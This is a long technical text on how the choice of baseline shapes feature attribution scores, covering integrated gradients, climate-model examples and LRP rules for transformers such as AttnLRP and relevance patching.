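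One-hot encoding represents each DNA letter by four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three. Only the letter present can get a nonzero gradient-times-input score, which compares it with having no letter at that position. As a result, two models that make the same predictions for every real sequence can give different scores. Suppose a linear model has weights of 3 for A and 1 for each of C, G and T at some position, and the sequence has an A there. The score is 3. Subtracting 1 from all four weights and adding 1 to the bias leaves the predictions for all real sequences unchanged, but lowers the score to 2. Subtracting and adding 3 instead lowers it to 0.

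A baseline of 0.25 for each letter solves this problem. The scores of the position's four numbers then add up to 1.5, the weight of A minus the average weight, in all three versions of the model. This sum measures how much an A in a real sequence adds compared with a random letter.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a zero baseline to explain a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They set the one-hot codes of the atoms and the features of atom pairs to zero. Pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. These figures are relative to a molecule whose atoms have no type, which is chemically impossible.

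A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as their baseline for text and acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. This argument applies only to trained embeddings, and a user can check it by measuring whether uninformative words have short vectors in their model.

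### Keeping zero when the output is not neutral

The object detector DETR fails the near-zero check, since it still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image. Cui and Fan conclude that the check is wrong and keep the black baseline. A detector has several outputs, including a class score and box coordinates, and a single input can hardly make all of them neutral. Finding an input that produces a desired output is also almost impossible. They therefore choose the baseline based on the input alone and explain how the network's output differs from its output on that baseline.

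They allow any image as the baseline but prefer black, arguing that people and models both understand an image through its pixel values, whose implicit reference is 0.

The case against the near-zero check is convincing, because integrated gradients can explain a difference from any starting output. The reason for preferring a black baseline is weaker, because black pixels can themselves be a feature, as in a picture of a black cat on snow. Many image networks also receive standardised pixels, for which 0 means the average colour, so the argument from numerical values and the argument for a black image can lead to different baselines. In practice, when Cui and Fan explain the edge of a box, they explain its distance from the edge that DETR predicts on a black image, which few users would ask about.

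### How the reference sets the question

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the question can change with the reference. They trained a small ReLU network on 70 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures at 10,512 grid points and predicts that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all the simulations. The averaging largely removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño. On ten other simulations, the network's average error was about 0.07 °C.

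They then explained the network's output of 15.4 °C for one simulated map of the year 2022, using four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the largest scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero input | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
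| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the explanation addresses why the Earth isn't at 0 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues read the map as a sign that the network has learned about the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the explanation addresses which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial climate. The Himalayas matter a great deal there but not with the zero baseline. Part of the reason may be that a place with an average temperature near 0 °C can't score much against a zero baseline, however useful it is for detecting warming.

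The polar regions warm strongly but get small scores with the pre-industrial baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much naturally to be reliable predictors. The 2025 baseline is used to explain why 2022 was slightly cooler. The 2025 map has a strong El Niño pattern, but the scores for it are very small, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore such fluctuations. A user who saw only the zero-baseline map would miss both findings.

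Mamalakis and colleagues used integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, and the two methods gave almost identical maps for each baseline. The differences between the maps therefore come from the baseline, not the method. They warn that a study comparing attribution methods has to use the same baseline for all of them, since otherwise researchers may mistake answers to different questions for disagreement between methods.

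A user of gradient-times-input or LRP-0 could approximate the pre-industrial comparison by subtracting each place's 1850–1880 average from its inputs, so that zero stands for that average, and adjusting the first-layer biases to match.

In the crow example, the baseline determines whether the feathers can get a nonzero score, even when the user has fixed the class. A single uninformative baseline therefore may not be enough for classifiers, although Mamalakis and colleagues think it should be, because the classes already define the alternatives.

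### Other baselines and their costs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats each baseline as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, so changing the baseline replaces one assumption with another.

Sarpong and Commey recommend a mean or blurred image for photographs. For ImageNet, the mean image is a uniform grey, so grey pixels would score zero instead of black ones. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its colours and removes the detail. But blurring hardly changes smooth areas, so a clear sky would score close to zero even if the classifier used it to recognise aeroplanes.

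Tests don't settle which of these is best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared them on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a measure based on inserting and deleting highly ranked pixels. Higher values are better:

| Method | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

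*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines and found no systematic effect of baseline choice across networks. Zero was the worst baseline for ordinary integrated gradients and the best for the paper's own method, which follows a different path from the baseline to the image. Switching between constant-colour baselines changed two measures of how well the maps located objects by at most 8.4%. Tests that delete pixels may favour baselines that resemble whatever replaces them.

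Another option is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients does this by averaging integrated gradients over examples from the training data. A black pixel can then get a score because most of the reference images aren't black at that position. In a linear model, however, averaging gives the same result as using the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i(x_i - x'_i)\big] = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big).$$

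A pixel with exactly the average value still scores zero, so averaging can only remove this blind spot through the model's nonlinearity.

Averaging works best when the reference examples have a clear meaning. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than using zero. Background events show what the detector records from collisions without the process of interest. For ordinary images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that the expected gradients method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

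Random noise can replace the training examples, which removes the need for access to the data. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* averages over images of noise centred on mid-grey. But *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, argues that noisy, black and blurred images are all very different from anything the model was meant to assess. Images of other patients are realistic, but their anatomy doesn't match that of the patient whose scan is being explained. The path between two patients' scans passes through images that could not come from any patient.

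The paper's preferred baseline is a counterfactual, a version of the same patient's image without the signs of the disease. This comes close to what a doctor would mean by the absence of a finding. But someone has to produce the image, usually with a generative model. Sarpong and Commey point out that when a generative model supplies replacements for missing features, users have to verify that model as well.

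Choosing a baseline explicitly therefore makes the comparison clear, but doesn't make it the right one. Higgs and colleagues list several candidates for a weather forecast, including the average for the time of year, a reference forecast and another member of the same ensemble of forecasts. All are defensible, and each gives a different comparison. Even if the baseline and the input are both physically possible, the straight line between them may pass through states that are not.

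### A trained stand-in for a missing word

Developers can also train a model to recognize a missing feature. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that zero vectors and random words are unlike anything in a standard language model's training data. When one of these replaces a word, the change in output may reflect the model's response to an unfamiliar input rather than the word's contribution.

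Their model, Steerling-8B, learned by reconstructing text in which a special mask token replaced some of the words. The proportion of masked words varied during training from none to all of them. The mask therefore became a familiar sign that a word is unknown. To score word $i$, they replace it with the mask and measure the fall in the output for a predicted word $y$:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

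where $\ell_y$ is the score for $y$ before the softmax. This is occlusion with a trained baseline in place of zero.

The advantage of a mask is that the model has been trained on masked inputs. However, developers have to plan for this during training, because models trained only to predict the next word are usually never given a mask. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison covers the whole design, including other interpretability features, so it doesn't show how much the mask alone affected performance.

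Even a mask token the model saw in training represents only one kind of absence. It marks the position of a hidden word that the model has to infer from the rest of the text. If the context makes the word obvious, masking it may hardly change the output, and the word gets a low score even if the model relied on it. Masking measures how much the word added to its context, which differs from what the text would have meant without the word.

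A trained mask does not fix gradient-times-input either, because the formula still measures each embedding from the zero vector. Integrated gradients could start from the mask's embedding, but the points between the mask and a real word would still be embeddings that did not occur in the model's training.

### What authors should disclose

Mamalakis and colleagues observed that geoscience papers typically didn't discuss the baseline at all. The checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 is meant to prevent such omissions. Its ten items cover three areas:

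- **The question:** the model and the output being explained, the definition of a feature and any processing of the heatmap, and the baseline.
- **The method:** the way it represents absent features, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and the approximation error.
- **The evidence:** checks that the scores depend on the model, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes.

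Under the checklist, authors should state the exact baseline or, if they average over several, the distribution and the number of samples. One worked example, which explains an image classifier with integrated gradients, specifies a baseline blurred with a radius setting of 30 pixels, a straight path with 200 steps and an integration error below 1%. It also includes a warning about possible artefacts from unrealistic images along the path. Another researcher could repeat the calculation from this description. Authors must still decide for themselves whether a blurred photograph is the right comparison for the reader's purpose.

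Both worked examples use methods with an explicit baseline. For gradient-times-input or LRP-0, the baseline entry would need to include the preprocessing, a description of the zero input in the original units, the network's output at that input, and the sum of the scores.

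## Whether the zero reading holds in transformers

In a language model, gradient-times-input measures every embedding from the zero vector. Whether the scores also add up to a comparison with that vector depends on the layers above the embeddings. Most language models are transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers for each one. Every layer has an attention step, where tokens take in information from each other, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in a stable range. In ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient-times-input is an exact comparison with zero because of a scaling property. Attention and normalisation both break that property, so the proof for ReLU networks doesn't carry over to transformers.

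### How each layer changes the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write gradient-times-input as a relevance rule for any differentiable layer. If the layer turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $y_j$, the chain rule gives

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a weighted sum this is LRP-0. In a transformer, gradient-times-input therefore still has a relevance rule for every layer, but the rule may not conserve relevance. Suppose every output is positively homogeneous of degree $k$. Differentiating $y_j(\alpha x) = \alpha^k y_j(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

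$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = k\,y_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_i R(x_i) = k \sum_j R(y_j).$$

A layer of degree $k$ multiplies the total relevance by $k$. ReLUs and weighted sums without bias terms have degree 1, so they leave the total unchanged.

Normalisation has degree 0. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a token's numbers by their root mean square. For the input $(1, 7)$, the root mean square is 5 and the output is $(0.2, 1.4)$. Doubling the input to $(2, 14)$ also doubles the root mean square and leaves the output unchanged. The gradient-times-input scores for the second output are $(-0.028, 0.028)$, which sum to zero although the output is 1.4. Adding a learned bias term afterwards would change the output but leave this sum at zero.

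Software adds a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The version called LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. Ali and colleagues prove that only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{Var}[x])$ of the relevance remains after LayerNorm, and call the loss "relevance collapse". With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about one millionth remains.

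The constant also makes the output at zero well defined, so we can compare the scores with the actual change in output. The second output is 0 at zero and 1.4 at $(1, 7)$, but nearly all of the rise happens very close to zero. Integrated gradients from zero gives $(-0.23, 1.63)$ when $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $(-0.42, 1.82)$ when $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$. Both pairs sum to 1.4, but the split depends on a constant that has almost no effect on the model's output. A numerical integral with 20 evenly spaced steps would miss the rise and give a total close to zero.

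Many transformers add each layer's result to a running total for the token and normalise only the copy that the next layer takes as input. The scores at the embeddings then need not sum to zero. Suppose a token's embedding is $(1, 3)$, a layer adds $(0, 4)$, and the model normalises the total of $(1, 7)$ before the output. For the second output, the embedding's scores sum to −0.016 and the scores of the layer's addition sum to 0.016. If every layer takes only normalised values as input and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the embeddings' total is the negative of the total for everything the layers added.

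This might explain why the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output when Ali and colleagues tested a transformer that classified handwritten digits. If that network normalises in this way, the evidence its layers add would lower the embeddings' total score.

A product of two activations has degree 2, so the scores for the earlier function $x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$ sum to 12, twice the output. Each score of 6 correctly equals the drop in output when that factor alone is set to zero, but the sum counts the product twice, because zeroing either factor removes all of it. Attention contains several such products, and so do the MLPs of many newer models, where one activation gates another by multiplying it.

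Softmax is not homogeneous of any degree. In attention, it turns a list of matching scores into weights that sum to 1. Matching scores of $(1.10, 0)$ give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and $(0, 0)$ gives 0.5 each, so the first weight rises by 0.25 from the zero input. Gradient-times-input for the first weight totals 0.21, which is a fair estimate of that rise but not of the weight. Adding 1 to both matching scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the gradient-times-input scores from $(0.21, 0)$ to $(0.39, -0.19)$.

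### Holding weights and scales fixed

Ali and colleagues repair the two steps they blame for the loss of conservation. For each input, they treat the attention weights as constants, so attention becomes a weighted sum, and they treat the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant too. Both steps then have degree 1. In the RMSNorm example, holding the root mean square at 5 changes the scores from $(-0.028, 0.028)$ to $(0, 1.4)$.

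With these rules, the scores added up to the output much more closely in both networks they checked. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to bias terms. They also tested the rankings by starting with a sentence made entirely of a token for unknown words, restoring the original words in order of relevance, and averaging the probability of the correct class along the way. For short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, most of the improvement over gradient-times-input came from fixing the normalisation. The average was 0.847 for gradient-times-input, 0.855 with fixed attention weights, 0.907 with fixed normalisation and 0.908 with both.

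For the handwritten digits, however, the same measure was 0.942 for gradient-times-input and 0.948 with both repairs. The ranking was almost as good without the repairs, even though the totals had been nearly anticorrelated with the output.

What the zero means also depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues attribute relevance to embeddings that already include each token's position encoding, so their zero removes both the word and its position. If the word embedding alone is the input, the position encoding acts as a bias term and receives its own share of the relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) criticises existing LRP methods for transformers because they ignore position encodings, which breaks conservation and discards the relevance of a token's position.

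### Propagating through softmax and products

Fixed attention weights have a cost. A token can affect the output by changing where the model attends, and this part of its influence receives no relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance through the softmax as well. They expand it around the actual input, which gives

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big),$$

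where $z_i$ is a matching score and $s_i$ is the resulting weight. The rest of the relevance goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ for each, which they compare to a "virtual bias term".

Earlier LRP variants made the softmax conserve relevance, either by spreading the bias share over the inputs or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its matching score. In one example from the language model LLaMa 2, both approaches produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. Relevances become very large when a matching score near zero receives relevance, because the next backward step divides by that score.

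AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, each factor gets 3, the same score that integrated gradients gives with a zero baseline. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split both from Shapley values with a zero baseline and from an expansion around the actual input.

The rule for normalisation is derived from an expansion around zero, but this is weak support for a zero reading. In the RMSNorm example with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the tangent at zero has a slope of 1,000 and gives a second output of 7,000, when the actual output is 1.4. The derivation puts the error of about −6,999 into a bias term and then assigns that term back to the input, so the rule is the same however bad the approximation is.

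AttnLRP thus has no single reference for the whole network, much like deep Taylor decomposition. It still did far better than gradient-times-input in tests. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with zero embeddings, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves:

| Method | Film reviews, LLaMa 2 | Next word in Wikipedia, LLaMa 2 |
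|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Fixed weights and scales (Ali and colleagues) | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The test uses zero as its replacement value, so an unfavourable baseline can't explain the low scores of gradient-times-input. Achtibat and colleagues attribute them to noisy gradients in deep models. Their integrated gradients result is harder to interpret because they used only 20 steps, which may have missed rapid changes near the baseline.

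### What the zero belongs to

All of these rules extend the rewriting that already worked for activation functions: ordinary gradient-times-input gives the scores once the software treats certain parts of the network as constants. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect the replacements for transformers:

| Layer | What the derivative treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The standard deviation or root mean square |
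| Activation function such as GELU or SiLU | The ratio of output to input |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Product of two activations | Half of the product's value |

Ali and colleagues' implementation changed only attention and normalisation, and Arras and colleagues point out that it had no special rule for the activation functions in the MLPs. AttnLRP keeps the ordinary derivative for softmax. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, also compute attention-aware LRP as the input times a gradient with modified local derivatives. They use it to find which variables in a time series influence which others. But their theorem is about squared gradients, and multiplying by the input can hide an influential variable whose values are usually close to zero.

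If we freeze the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation ratios at their values for $x$, we get a network $f_x$ that is linear apart from its bias terms. It gives the same output as the original at $x$, and its gradient-times-input scores sum exactly to $f_x(x) - f_x(0)$, so the zero reading is exact for $f_x$. But $f_x(0)$ is the output for zero embeddings with the attention weights and scales computed from $x$. The original model would compute new weights and scales for a zero input, so it may never produce this output.

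For products, the table's rewriting gives the right scores but not an exact comparison with zero. At $(3, 2)$ it replaces $x_1x_2$ with $x_1x_2/2 + 3$, which falls by only 3 when we set both factors to zero, while the scores sum to 6. The comparison becomes exact if we freeze one factor at a time and average the two results, which gives $\tfrac12(2x_1 + 3x_2)$.

A single attention head shows how far the frozen model can be from the original. Suppose two tokens have the values 2.10 and 1, and their matching scores equal these values. The weights are again 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is the weighted average, 1.82. Here are the actual falls in the output, followed by the falls that each method's scores predict:

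| | First token removed | Second token removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall, values set to zero | 1.09 | −0.05 | 1.82 |
| Actual fall, tokens masked out | 0.82 | −0.27 | undefined |
| Gradient-times-input | 2.01 | 0.04 | 2.05 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 1.57 | 0.25 | 1.82 |
| AttnLRP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.03 |

Fixed weights give the correct total but overstate the effect of the first token, because in the real head much of the attention shifts to the second token when the first becomes zero. AttnLRP gives exactly half of the gradient-times-input scores here, since each token's influence passes through one product. Its total is far too low, but its individual scores happen to be closest to the actual falls when values are set to zero. Masking a token prevents the others from attending to it, while a zero token still receives a share of the attention, so the two kinds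 of removal give different answers.

### Replacing zero with a comparison prompt

LRP rules don't have to be combined with a zero reference. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use them to estimate the results of activation patching, an experiment that replaces the activation of one component of a model with its activation on a second prompt and measures how the output changes. Their method, relevance patching, gives the component $n$ the score

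$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \rho_n(x),$$

where $x'$ is the second prompt and $\rho_n(x)$ is the modified gradient from LRP. Ordinary LRP would multiply $\rho_n(x)$ by $n(x)$. The older method, attribution patching, uses the same difference with the ordinary gradient.

One experiment compared relevance patching and the gradient-based estimate with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, whose name the model has to predict. The second prompt in each pair swaps the names, so the comparison has a clear meaning. Across eight models and three types of component, relevance patching correlated better with the real effects in 23 of 24 cases. In the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for the gradient-based estimate and 0.956 for relevance patching. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model,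 relevance patching reached only 0.55 to 0.62.

Both estimates use the same explicit reference, so the improvement comes from the modified gradient. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed only the treatment of normalisation and activation functions, so fixed attention weights can't explain the improvement. The experiment scores internal components and requires a suitable second prompt, which may not exist for free-form text.

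### Comparing the scores with leaving tokens out

In October 2025, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested whether LRP scores match the effect of removing tokens. They used versions of the language model BERT-base that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each token, they masked it out of the attention and measured the change in the score of the predicted class. They then correlated these changes with the attribution scores:

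| Method | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Fixed weights and scales | 0.52 | 0.26 |

None of the methods predicts the effect of removal well, and the simpler rules match or beat AttnLRP. You et al. offer two explanations, one of which is that AttnLRP's rule for products depends on how the software groups the factors. At $(2, 3, 4)$ the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24. AttnLRP gives the factors relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the software computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24 under either grouping. Gradient-times-input, which lacks the repair, gives each factor 24 and so matches removal exactly on this function.

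They confirmed the dependence on grouping in a small attention network without softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Two versions with the same weights computed the same function but grouped their matrix multiplications differently. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. The correlations between each version's scores and the effect of setting single pixels to zero were 0.07 and −0.07.

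The other explanation is the softmax. It returns equal weights even when the matching scores contain no information, and AttnLRP may treat this default as evidence. The tangent at the input can also miss the large change when a token disappears. To locate the error, You and colleagues switched off propagation through the softmax in selected layers. On the short reviews, switching it off in the last six of the twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching it off in the first five raised it only to 0.26. They conclude that the middle and late layers cause most of the error. The long reviews support this less clearly, since switching it off in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

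Switching off the softmax also removes the equal split between attention weights and values, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. In addition, You et al. rescale each map so that its scores sum to one. If a map's total is negative, this reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the map's correlation, which may have pulled some of the average correlations towards zero.

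The results are good evidence against reading these scores as the effect of removing a token. They are weaker evidence about a comparison with zero, because the text experiments mask tokens instead of setting their embeddings to zero, and no experiment includes plain gradient-times-input. You and colleagues also caution that masking may produce unfamiliar inputs, and that their results cover only BERT and a very small network.

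The effect of leaving out one token is not the final standard either. In tests that removed many tokens in order of importance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than the single-token effects did on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.78). Its lead was much larger on the long reviews (6.36 against 3.14), where tokens were removed in groups of 16. Occlusion showed the same weakness on large sets of features.

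### Zero and token-based baselines within a layer

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) study the choice of baseline inside each transformer layer. Their method, layer-wise integrated gradients, measures how much each token contributes to another token's representation, separately for the attention step and for the block that contains the MLP. In June 2026 they compared baselines on BERT-base using 1,700 sentences.

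For attention, the method can start with every token's representation at zero, or with every token equal to the target token, whose new representation the method explains. With this second baseline, the scores measure what the other tokens add to what the target already contains. The target itself always scores zero, so Suzuki and colleagues also tried estimating its share from the zero-baseline scores.

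To check a combination of baselines, they multiplied the attention and MLP contributions along each path through the layer and measured the distance between the result and integrated gradients for the whole layer. A smaller distance means better agreement. With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the distance was 0.777 when attention and the MLP also used zero, and 0.769 when attention used the token-based baseline with the estimated share. The distance was 0.214 when the whole layer and attention both used a token-based baseline.

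The much lower figure doesn't show that the token-based baseline is better in general. Changing the whole-layer baseline also changes the scores that the combination has to reproduce, and Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across these groups. The test measures whether the parts match the whole, and they could match even if the comparison with the baseline is uninformative.

The choice of baseline hardly mattered for the MLP block, where using zero instead of the attention output from the token-based baseline changed the distance by at most about 0.001. Part of the reason may be that the contributions are rescaled to sum to one. But zero also has a more natural meaning here than at the attention step, where it means that every token has an empty representation, which no sentence produces. The input to the MLP block is what attention adds to a token, and the token's existing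 representation stays in place, so a zero input means that the attention heads contribute nothing.
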